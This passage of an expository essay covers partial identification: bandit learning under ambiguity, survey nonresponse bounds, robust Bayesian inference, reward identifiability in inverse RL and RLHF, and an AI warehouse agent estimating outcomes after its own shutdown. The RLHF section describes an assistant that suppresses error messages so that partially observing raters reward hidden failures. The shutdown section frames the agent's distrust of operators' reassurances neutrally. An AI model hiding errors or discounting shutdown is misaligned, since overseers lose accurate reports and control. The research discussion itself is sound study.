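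$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round *t*. Suppose the agent chooses in each round between the ticket and a sure 0.3. If the right interval is [0.4, 0.8], the ticket guarantees 0.4, so *V*\* is 0.4. An agent with low regret must earn an average of nearly 0.4 or more. The standard doesn't require it to predict when the probability will be 0.8.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a learner can keep its regret, the total shortfall over *T* rounds, at about √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, with computing time that grows polynomially. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

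Their result requires actions and outcomes to be points in balls of known size, and the reward to be a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome, and the environment may use any distribution whose average satisfies them. For every action, the set of solutions must pass well inside the ball of outcomes, not just touch its edge. The learner must know the number of rounds in advance, and its hypotheses must include the true one. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably does not exist.

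They first describe a simpler learner, with regret of about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, to show how a set can be learned. It starts with a very small guess about which average outcomes are possible, picks the action with the best worst case under that guess, and repeats the action for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. The learner needs only evidence that its guess is too small, which long-run averages can provide. It may never discover parts of the true set that the environment never uses, but it loses nothing by this.

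The beliefs of an agent with such a guarantee can therefore remain ambiguous forever, but the agent has no preference gaps, because it ranks actions by the maxmin rule.

### Predictions that leave the answer open

*Ambiguous Online Learning*, by Kosoy (2025), removes both rewards and probabilities from the problem. She argues that when a process keeps changing, it is not always clear what the probabilities of its outcomes mean. Her learner instead predicts a set of possible outcomes. For a moving car, for example, physics and the car's design limit where it can go next, but the learner makes no assumptions about the driver.

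A prediction α is correct if it contains the observed outcome *y* and includes nothing that the true hypothesis *h*\* excludes in the current situation *x*:

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

The learner can thus predict too little change or too much. If it sees a parked car and predicts only that the car will stay still, it is wrong when the driver pulls away. It is also wrong, whatever the driver does, to allow for the car reaching full speed within a second.

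Kosoy proves that if the number of possible outcomes is finite and the learner's list includes a true hypothesis, the smallest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee over *N* predictions either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*, depending on the list. Even a learner that eventually stops making mistakes may not know the whole set of possible outcomes. If the driver never reverses, the learner can leave reversing out of every prediction without ever being wrong.

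## What if different hypotheses predict the same data?

An agent can fail to learn what it wants to know even if it knows exactly how to interpret its observations and its environment never changes. This happens when each possible observation is equally likely under two hypotheses that imply different answers to the agent's question.

Economists and statisticians call this partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a parameter as partially identified if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it. The compatible values form the identified set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates this problem from that of small samples by assuming that the researcher knows the distribution of the data, and then asking what she can learn about the parameter. If several values are still possible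 under that assumption, no sample can narrow them to one.

### People who do not answer

The economist Charles Manski analysed the simplest case in 1989. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people found a job after a training course. She contacts people at random and 80% of them answer, of whom 60% have found a job. The other 20% never answer, so all of them may have found jobs, or none. The overall share therefore lies between

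$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0=0.48\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times0.6+0.2\times1=0.68$$

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the width of this interval equals the share of missing outcomes. A larger sample only locates the two ends more accurately. Going from 100 people to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the lower end from about 0.05 to 0.005, but the ends stay 0.20 apart. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that such bounds are sharp, meaning that the same data cannot yield a narrower valid interval without further information or assumptions.

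Questions about causes have the same structure, because the researcher sees how each person fared either with the course or without it, but never both. Suppose half the population took the course, and 70% of them found a job, compared with 40% of the others. Without assumptions, the course's average effect on the chance of finding a job could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.65. When the outcome is either success or failure, this interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports that William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide. Manski made them useful by combining them with modest assumptions.

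### What assumptions add

In the survey, each added assumption restricts the share of non-respondents who found a job:

| Assumption about non-respondents | Their share with a job | Overall share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| They do no better than respondents | 0 to 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.12 |
| They differ from respondents by at most 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.04 |
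| They do exactly as well as respondents | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The third row is an example of what *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption, which limits the difference between the average outcomes that the researcher can and cannot observe. She can't use the survey to determine which row is right, because all four assumptions concern only people who never answer and are therefore compatible with any answers she receives.

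Data can refute some other assumptions. Suppose two interviewers contact separate groups, and the researcher assumes that both groups have the same share of people with jobs. The first interviewer gets the answers above. The second gets answers from 90% of his group, and 70% of those who answer have a job, so the share in his group lies between 0.63 and 0.73. If the two shares are equal, they must lie between 0.63 and 0.68, a range one quarter as wide as the first interviewer's interval. But if 80% of the second interviewer's respondents had a job, his interval would run from 0.72 to 0.82. The two intervals would not overlap, so the assumption would have to be false, although overlapping intervals would not show that it is true.

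A researcher who wants a single number can always find an assumption that produces one. Molinari recalls that Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned against doing so in 1950. She recommends reporting how much each assumption shrinks the identified set, so that readers can see which part of a conclusion comes from the data.

### One likelihood for two hypotheses

With the changing urns, the agent had several likelihoods for a black ball because it did not know what the administrator had done. In the survey, each response has a single likelihood. The next person contacted will report a job with probability 0.48, report no job with probability 0.32, and not answer with probability 0.20, whether all the non-respondents have jobs or none do. The researcher's ambiguity about the next observation can therefore disappear while her ambiguity about the overall share of people with jobs remains.

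The same gap in a theory can lead to either problem, depending on what the agent assumes. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2009) studies a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. Sometimes either firm could profit alone, but not if both entered, and the theory does not determine which one enters. Moon and Schorfheide assume that the first firm enters in such cases with an unknown probability, which is the same in all markets of one type. Every hypothesis then has a single likelihood. With enough data, the agent learns how often each firm enters, but it may never learn the profits that explain this.

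Epstein and Seo study a similar game between airlines but do not assume that this probability is constant. Their policy maker therefore has several likelihoods and still faces ambiguity about the next market as well.

### What Bayes' rule leaves alone

All hypotheses in an identified set have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds. An agent that initially thinks "all the non-respondents have jobs" is three times as likely as "none of them do" will still think so after a million answers.

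To state this generally, let φ stand for everything the data can reveal. In the survey, φ consists of the share of people who answer and the share of those who have a job. Let θ be the quantity of interest, here the overall share with a job. Then

$$P(\theta\mid\text{data})=\int P(\theta\mid\varphi)\,dP(\varphi\mid\text{data})$$

The data change the agent's beliefs about φ but not the conditional prior *P*(θ | φ). Moon and Schorfheide credit this insight to Joseph Kadane, who published it in 1974. They prove that, under regularity conditions, as the sample grows, the agent's beliefs about θ approach the conditional prior evaluated at the best estimate of φ.

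Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a randomly chosen member of the population has found a job. Anna initially thinks the share of non-respondents with jobs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while Ben expects it to be 0.9. With unlimited data, Anna values the ticket at 0.58 and Ben values it at 0.66, so Anna prefers a sure 0.60 and Ben prefers the ticket. Both have precise beliefs, and their valuations differ only because their priors do. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not remove this difference, because it only implies that Anna and Ben will come to agree about data they will eventually see.

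A unanimity agent that admits every conditional prior cannot rank the ticket against any sure sum from 0.48 to 0.68. If the sure sum is 0.60, the agent prefers the ticket only when the ticket is sweetened by more than 0.12, and prefers the sure sum only when that sum is sweetened by more than 0.08. These amounts do not shrink as the survey continues. The agent values a bet on a randomly chosen respondent at exactly 0.60, so it has no such gap for that bet.

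Under partial identification, two kinds of interval that normally agree in large samples also differ. A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the agent's posterior probability. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that covers the true value at least 90% of the time, wherever that value lies. After 10,000 people, Anna's credible interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.67, inside the identified set. A confidence interval must allow for the true value being at either end of that set, so it runs from about 0.474 to 0.686. In the 2012 version of their paper, Moon and Schorfheide recommend that researchers report an estimate of the identified set and describe the conditional prior alongside any credible interval.

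### Keeping every conditional prior

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, avoid choosing a conditional prior. They use one prior for φ, because data will eventually correct it, and combine it with every possible distribution inside each identified set. They then update each prior in the resulting class separately.

The lowest probability of a claim about θ is the posterior probability that the whole identified set satisfies the claim, and the highest is the posterior probability that at least part of the set does. After 100 people with answers in the proportions above, the claim that more than half the population found a job has a probability of at least about 0.34, because the lower end of the identified set may be above one half. After 10,000 people, the agent is almost certain that the lower end is below one half and the upper end above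 it, so the probability of the claim can be almost anything from 0 to 1. More data has made the probability of this claim more ambiguous, although the agent's range of expected values for the overall share is still about 0.20 wide.

Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that this range of expected values converges to the identified set if it has no holes, and otherwise to the smallest interval containing it. They also propose measuring how much a single prior contributes to a result by comparing its credible interval with one that holds under every conditional prior. Suppose an agent regards all shares within 0.1 of the respondents' share as equally likely for the non-respondents. With unlimited data, its 90% credible interval for the overall share is 0.036 wide, while the interval that holds under every conditional prior is 0.20 wide. Choosing a single prior therefore makes the interval 82% narrower.

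This contribution can be large in real research. Macroeconomists often estimate the effects of interest-rate changes with structural vector autoregressions, models in which many sets of underlying shocks explain the same data equally well. Researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming, for example, that certain effects are positive. Giacomini and Kitagawa reanalysed a standard model of monetary policy and found that these sign assumptions revealed little on their own, and that the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the conditional prior. Assuming that some effects are exactly zero narrowed the results and could make them informative about whether output rises or falls. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that researchers have also traced much of the apparent information in other applications to the conditional prior.

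*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies Giacomini and Kitagawa's class of priors to decisions so that the chosen policy does not depend on a conditional prior that data cannot revise. Giacomini and Kitagawa do not argue that a rational agent must use many priors.

### A policy tested elsewhere

An agent with many priors must also decide when to consider the worst case. It can wait for the data and then choose the action with the best worst case, or it can choose a complete plan in advance. Cheaheon Lim compares these approaches in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, using the example of a policy that researchers have studied in one population and officials may introduce in another.

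The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population differs from that by at most 1, so it is between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. Suppose the study's report, favourable or unfavourable, is right 90% of the time. If the officials allow for every distribution within the two intervals, the expected effect in the target population is between −1 and 1 before the study. It is between −2.6 and −0.6 after an unfavourable report, and between 0.6 and 2.6 after a favourable one. Even a perfect study would leave a range of width 2, because it does not measure the difference between the populations.

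The two reports are equally likely, and averaging the two later ranges gives −1 to 1 again. This extends a property of ordinary Bayesian beliefs, which always average back to the prior.

Now suppose the officials also believe that the difference between the populations is zero on average. Every prior they keep must then give the target effect an expected value of 0. After the report, the expected value ranges from −2.4 to −0.8 if the news is bad, or from 0.8 to 2.4 if it is good. Averaging the two worst cases makes a plan to approve the policy whatever the study finds appear to be worth −0.8, although every prior values it at 0. This calculation assumes a target effect of size 3 after bad news and size 1 after good news, and no prior in the original set can justify both assumptions at once.

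Lim's main theorem identifies when this cannot happen. If all the priors make the same predictions about the data, the updated sets average back to the original set exactly when the ambiguity is of the partially identified kind. That is, the agent has one distribution over what the data can reveal and, inside each identified set, a set of distributions from which it can choose independently of its choices in the other identified sets. The belief that the average difference is zero breaks this condition because it links the two intervals.

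The condition still allows an agent to limit its ambiguity *inside* each identified set. In the survey, an agent could give 75% of the weight to the view that non-respondents do as well as respondents, and leave the other 25% open to any distribution. Even with unlimited data, its range for the overall share would remain 0.57 to 0.62, a gap of 0.05 rather than the full 0.20.

Lim concludes that an agent should condition on the data before taking the worst case only if its ambiguity is of this kind. Otherwise, the method brings in beliefs that the agent had excluded. Lim judges the method against choosing the whole plan in advance, though the agent may later want to depart from that plan (dynamic inconsistency). When the ambiguity is of this kind, an agent that conditions first also never expects to do worse with a more informative study. The theorem does not cover an ordinary urn of unknown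 composition, since priors that disagree about the composition usually also disagree about the draws.

### A test for partial identification

A question has this problem if knowing the exact distribution of the data would not settle the answer. For an urn with a fixed composition, knowing the distribution of the draws would be enough, because it is the same as the composition. In the survey, the researcher would learn only that 48% report a job, 32% report no job and 20% do not answer, which would not settle the answer.

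The result depends on which data the agent can collect. Suppose the researcher sends someone to visit the non-respondents, who reaches half of them and finds that 30% have a job. The overall share must then lie between 0.51 and 0.61, a narrowing that another million questionnaires could not have produced. If the half reached was random, the range narrows to a single value, 0.54. Similarly, assigning places on the training course by lottery would determine its average effect, which the original records could only place between −0.35 and 0.65. An agent that wants to know what a person values, or what happens after its own shutdown, can also check whether data it could collect would settle the question, but it may have no equivalent of the visit or the lottery.

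## Can observing people settle what they want?

The survey researcher lacked answers from a fifth of the people she contacted. An observer with a complete record of a person's behaviour can still face an identified set with many members when inferring what that person values, because different wants can lead to the same actions.

Computer scientists usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each step in which she takes action *a* in situation *s* and ends up in situation *s*′. Her return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Her policy is her rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover her reward function from her observed behaviour.

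Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is always zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal when nothing is rewarded. To get a single answer, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. They had to supply this criterion themselves because every reward function in the set fitted the data equally well.

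### Strong preferences and careful choices

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under the logistic choice model, the probability that she picks tea is

$$P(\text{tea})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_{\text{tea}}-u_{\text{coffee}})}}$$

Here *u* is utility and β measures how consistently she picks the option she prefers. If β is zero, she chooses at random. The natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about 1, so β times the utility difference is about 1. That fits someone who likes tea much more than coffee but chooses carelessly, as well as someone who likes it slightly more and chooses carefully. Watching her longer makes the estimate of 73% more accurate but can't show which of these is true.

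For one person, the scale of her utilities doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes none of her preferences, even between gambles. The scale matters when an agent weighs one person's wants against another's. Suppose Anna picks tea 73% of the time, Ben picks coffee 88% of the time, and they have to share a pot. The product of consistency and preference strength is about 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben. If they are equally consistent, his preference is twice as strong as hers, and coffee gives the higher total utility. If he is four times as consistent, his preference is only half as strong, and tea is better.

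People who rate the outputs of AI systems differ in this way too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways they differ. It leaves open when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify reward functions for individual raters or groups.

### Rewards now and rewards later

An observer can also misjudge when a person receives her rewards. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation, and define a new reward function by

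$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. Suppose a woman walks to her office either through a park or along a high street. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be −4 for the park, 5 for the high street, and 0 for her home and the office.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | −1.6 |
| Park to office | 10 | 14 |
| Home to high street | 0 | 4.5 |
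| High street to office | 10 | 5 |

The park route has a return of 11 under both reward functions, and the high street has a return of 9. An observer who sees her walk through the park every day can't tell whether she enjoys the walk or puts up with it because arriving from there is especially pleasant.

The returns match because each Φ added on entering a situation is subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only the value of Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every route. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping and positive rescaling never change the best policy, and that any other change to the reward may do so unless one assumes more about the environment.

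The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If γ falls to 0.5 while the rewards in the table stay the same, the park is still better under the original rewards, by 7 to 5, but the high street is better under the shaped rewards, by 7 to 5.4. The route chosen by a more impatient walker with the same reward function would therefore show which column is right.

### What each kind of data leaves open

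Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function each of several kinds of data leaves undetermined. They assumed unlimited data, a known environment and a correct model of how people choose, including the value of β when choices are noisy.

| What the observer learns from | What remains undetermined |
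|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping, and rewards for steps that never come within reach |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete histories | The same, and the scale |
| The policy of someone who chooses noisily | Shaping, and how an action's reward depends on its result |
| The policy of someone who always chooses optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

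For histories and lotteries, the shaping must give every starting point the same Φ.

Noise in people's choices helps an observer, because how often someone picks the option she likes less reveals how strong her preference is. Someone who never makes mistakes picks tea every time, whether she likes it slightly more than coffee or much more. Suppose an observer knows only that she ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*. If *A* has a utility of 1 and *C* a utility of 0, *B* could be anywhere between, and the observer cannot tell whether she would prefer *B* to a coin toss between *A* and *C*. Ten well-chosen questions comparing *B* with lotteries over *A* and *C*, each halving the range, would locate the utility of *B* to within 0.001.

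Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the observer only wants to find the best policy in the same environment. How the reward depends on results matters when the environment changes. Suppose a woman regularly walks to a café that is open half the time. Her average reward for the walk is 5, which could mean 10 when the café is open and 0 when it is closed, or the reverse. If the café extends its hours to 90% of the time, the walk is worth 9 under one reward function and 1 under the other.

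Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be unlimited. Take any action whose consequences differ between the old and new environments, and choose any average reward for it. Some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. This holds even if the consequences differ only slightly, but the rewards then have to be extreme. If the café is open 51% of the time and the observer assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the walk must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1. A plausible limit on the size of rewards can therefore remove much of the ambiguity when the environment changes only slightly.

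### When two policies are enough

Observing people in different circumstances can sometimes identify the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who maximise their return plus a bonus for randomising, with weight λ. Such agents take better actions more often but give every action a positive probability. The reward *f* depends only on the situation and the action. If one agent's policy is π, the reward functions that fit it are exactly those of the form

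$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here *T* gives the probability of each next situation, and *v* can be any function of the situation. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

Now suppose the observer sees two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant, if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

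$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all situations and actions only if *w* or $\tilde w$ is constant. The tildes mark the second agent's problem. In the example, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns, so the condition will hold if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

The observer must also know λ, both discount factors, both sets of transition probabilities and both policies. If λ is unknown, the rewards have no fixed scale, like the tea drinker's utilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that fit may not include the true one. In its experiments, though, once the observer had seen enough different experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function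 to fit every expert.

### If the person's rationality is unknown

These theorems assume that the observer knows how the person turns her wants into actions. But people make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer the mistakes as well as the wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour cannot separate the two, even if the observer knows the person's entire policy.

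We can describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. A pair fits the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Opposite wants can fit equally well. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Then

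$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The tea drinker may prefer tea and usually pick the drink she prefers, or she may prefer coffee and usually pick the drink she likes less, with β equal to −1. The logistic model excludes the second possibility only because it assumes β is positive. Watching her in more environments wouldn't help, since both combinations of preference and β imply the same behaviour everywhere.

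When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.

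Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can construct them from the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner always produces π. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.

A reasonable pair would have to describe her mistakes in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to include the size of every such bias, and people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd pairs.

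This last step is a conjecture. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by calculating plans from her wants, the reasonable pair might be about as short as the absurd ones. The reversed pair would still be a serious alternative, because it needs only two extra minus signs. A prior based on program length might slightly favour one of the two, by an amount that depends on the programming language, but no observation would change their relative odds.

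Whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, under some reward function it would fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that avoiding this requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such assumptions can be simple and still single out a reasonable reward function. For the tea drinker, it is enough to assume that, more often than not, she picks the drink she prefers.

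### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers of AI systems often learn what people want from direct comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs, and further training adjusts the AI system to score well under that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with a favourable case, in which raters see everything and follow the logistic model with a known β. Unlimited comparisons then determine the return of every history up to an added constant, and therefore the best policy.

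A rater who sees only part of what happened has to judge by the return she expects, given what she saw. Two return functions then lead to the same answers if their difference has the same average under her beliefs after every observation. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons identify the return up to a constant exactly when the only such difference a reward function could produce is a constant.

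In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed them. Suppose the rater thinks there is a one in four chance that it did, and her comparisons imply that she values a successful installation at 5 on average. She may value success at 5 in both cases. But her comparisons would be the same if she valued it at 20 with the messages suppressed and 0 otherwise, which also averages to 5. An assistant that adopted this second set of values would hide its errors.

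A rater's answers can fit several return functions even if the developers model her beliefs correctly. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, several return functions still fitted the answers. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which the rater sees only part of what happens, but her answers are still enough to identify the return function.

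### Raters who disagree

Differences between raters are another source of ambiguity. If half the answers favour output *A* and half favour *B*, the raters may be choosing at random, they may have stable but opposite preferences, or they may have no strict preference and be guessing because they must answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, and that two further kinds of data can:

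| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Declines to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half always prefer *A*, half always *B* | 50% | Never | Never |
| Have no strict preference | 50% | 50% | Always |

The repeated-question test assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers that first answer and repeats it, random answers will look like stable disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

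The "non-binary" answers include ties, refusals and options that the rater finds incomparable, so letting her abstain doesn't show whether she is indifferent or has a preference gap. Slightly improving one of the options, known as sweetening, could show which it is.

With three or more outputs, pairwise comparisons can also hide which preferences people hold. Suppose half of a population ranks the outputs *A*, *B*, *C* and the other half ranks them *C*, *B*, *A*. The population then splits evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them *B*, *A*, *C* and half *C*, *A*, *B*, although the output nobody ranks last is then *A* instead of *B*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that identifying such a mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three outputs.

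Comparisons also determine utilities only up to an added constant, and only among items that similar comparisons link together (*ResponseRank*, 2025). If raters compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, their comparisons don't determine the value of a poem relative to a proof.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when no set of utilities reproduces the observed choices, fitting the logistic model yields the model's closest approximation to them. The fitted utilities may therefore predict choices well without describing what anyone wants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers may have no preference behind them, and that researchers lack the tools to tell which.

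### Which options stay unranked?

Suppose an agent's only aim is to give a person what she wants, and it prefers one option to another only if every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks them that way. The agent is unsure of a fact about her, so any gaps in its preferences are belief-based. Rescaling her rewards creates no gap, because all the candidates still rank her options the same way. Shaping doesn't create one either, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

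Adding a constant to every reward is sure to preserve the ranking of options only if they all last equally long. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of continuing forever by 10, and subtracting 1 lowers it by 10. Neither change affects the value of stopping immediately, which is zero. An agent that learned only from tasks that never end may therefore know the best way to continue but not whether continuing is better than stopping.

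Other ambiguities leave gaps of limited size. Suppose again that the person ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*, and the agent also knows that she prefers *B* to a lottery with a 25% chance of *A* and a 75% chance of *C*. If *A* has a utility of 1 and *C* has a utility of 0, the utility of *B* is between 0.25 and 1. The agent still can't tell whether she prefers *B* to a coin toss between *A* and *C*, which has a utility of 0.5.

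Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. If the agent has to pick one of the two, this rule selects *B*, which can lose at most 0.25, while the coin toss can lose up to 0.5. The maxmin rule selects the coin toss, because its value never falls below 0.5. Both rules let the agent act without revealing what the person would prefer.

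If the agent assumes nothing about how rational the person is, its candidate reward functions include some function and its exact opposite. Whenever one of these ranks an option above another, its opposite ranks them the other way, so the agent can't rank the two options. Sweetening an option can't close this gap, because any change that improves it under one reward function makes it worse under the other.

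## What can an agent learn about events after its own shutdown?

An agent can try to learn what people value by watching them, but it cannot observe what happens while it is off. Its own experience therefore contains no data about the results of a shutdown.

Suppose an AI agent manages a warehouse. At the start of each week, the operators either let it run or shut it down until Sunday and do the work themselves. A week is good if every order leaves on time. Each week has two potential outcomes, one for each choice. *Y*(run) is 1 if the week would be good with the agent running and 0 otherwise, and *Y*(off) is defined the same way for a shutdown. The effect of a shutdown on that week is *Y*(off) − *Y*(run).

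Nobody can see both numbers for the same week. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and credits the underlying model to Donald Rubin. Imbens and Rubin point out in *Causality* that before a choice, either outcome could still be observed, but afterwards at most one can.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist whose equipment has always given the same reading may assume that it would have given that reading today. A statistician may instead estimate the average effect, rather than the effect in a single case, by comparing cases that received one treatment with cases that received the other. Both approaches need assumptions that usually can't be tested.

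The statistician also needs data on both options. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) states this as an assumption called "overlap", which means that every type of case has some chance of receiving each treatment. The warehouse may have overlap, but the agent's own observations do not, because they all come from weeks in which it ran. It may learn that 70% of those weeks are good, but its probability of a good week after a shutdown can still be anything from 0 to 1. Observing more weeks in which it runs would not narrow this range.

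Other people may know more than the agent. The warehouse staff see whether orders leave on time when the agent is off, and they can tell the agent. Perhaps nobody knows what would happen if every warehouse shut down its agent at once, but the operators could try it and find out. No trial can show how last week would have gone if the operators had chosen differently.

### What reports can add

After a restart, the agent can read about the weeks it missed. Suppose the operators shut it down in 20% of weeks, and 60% of those weeks were good. The agent can't see how the other 80% would have gone with a shutdown, just as the answers of people who didn't respond to the survey are missing. If the operators had shut the agent down every week, the share of good weeks could have been anywhere from 12% to 92%.

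*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives these bounds for records of choices that nobody randomised. The interval is wide because the operators may have picked quiet weeks for their shutdowns. If they keep choosing weeks in the same way, the agent can still expect the next shutdown to go well with probability 0.60. But it can learn nothing from the reports about a shutdown in a week when the operators would normally let it run.

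If a lottery chose the weeks, the interval would narrow to a single value, 0.60. The agent could also narrow it by assuming that running never turns a good week into a bad one, which is an example of what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Every week that would be good without the agent is then also good with it, so the upper bound falls to the overall share of good weeks, 0.68. This assumption favors the agent, which can't confirm it from what it observes while running.

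The agent must also assume some stability to apply old reports to a new shutdown. Holland discusses the assumptions that it doesn't matter when a treatment happens and that an earlier treatment doesn't affect later outcomes. Either could fail here, since the staff may get better at working without the agent. A final shutdown may also differ from a temporary one, because staff who expect the agent back on Monday can leave the difficult orders for it.

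An agent can learn about final shutdowns from records of other agents. Suppose thousands of similar warehouses choose by lottery which agents to shut down for good, and 60% of these shutdowns go well. The agent can use 60% as the probability that its own shutdown would go well if it considers itself exchangeable with the others, meaning that its probabilities would stay the same if it swapped places with any of them. It can partly check this by comparing its results with theirs from weeks when the agents were running. A large difference would be evidence against exchangeability, but a close match would not prove that their shutdowns would also have similar results.

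The agent may also have to rely on an operator who tells it that 60% of shutdowns go well. Suppose it thinks such statements are right with probability at least 0.9, and has no idea of the true share if they are wrong. Its probability that a shutdown will go well is then between 0.54 and 0.64. The agent can check the operator's honesty about events it sees, but it must assume that he is equally honest about shutdowns, where it could not catch a lie and he may want to sound reassuring.

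| Source of information | Main assumption | Probability of a good result after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's running weeks | None | 0 to 1 |
| Reports read after restarts | The reports are accurate and conditions are stable | 0.12 to 0.92 |
| The same reports | Also, a lottery chose the weeks | 0.60 |
| Records of other agents | This agent's probability differs from theirs by at most 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
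| The same records | The agents are exchangeable | 0.60 |
| An operator's statement | It is right with probability at least 0.9 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

### When only surviving agents keep records

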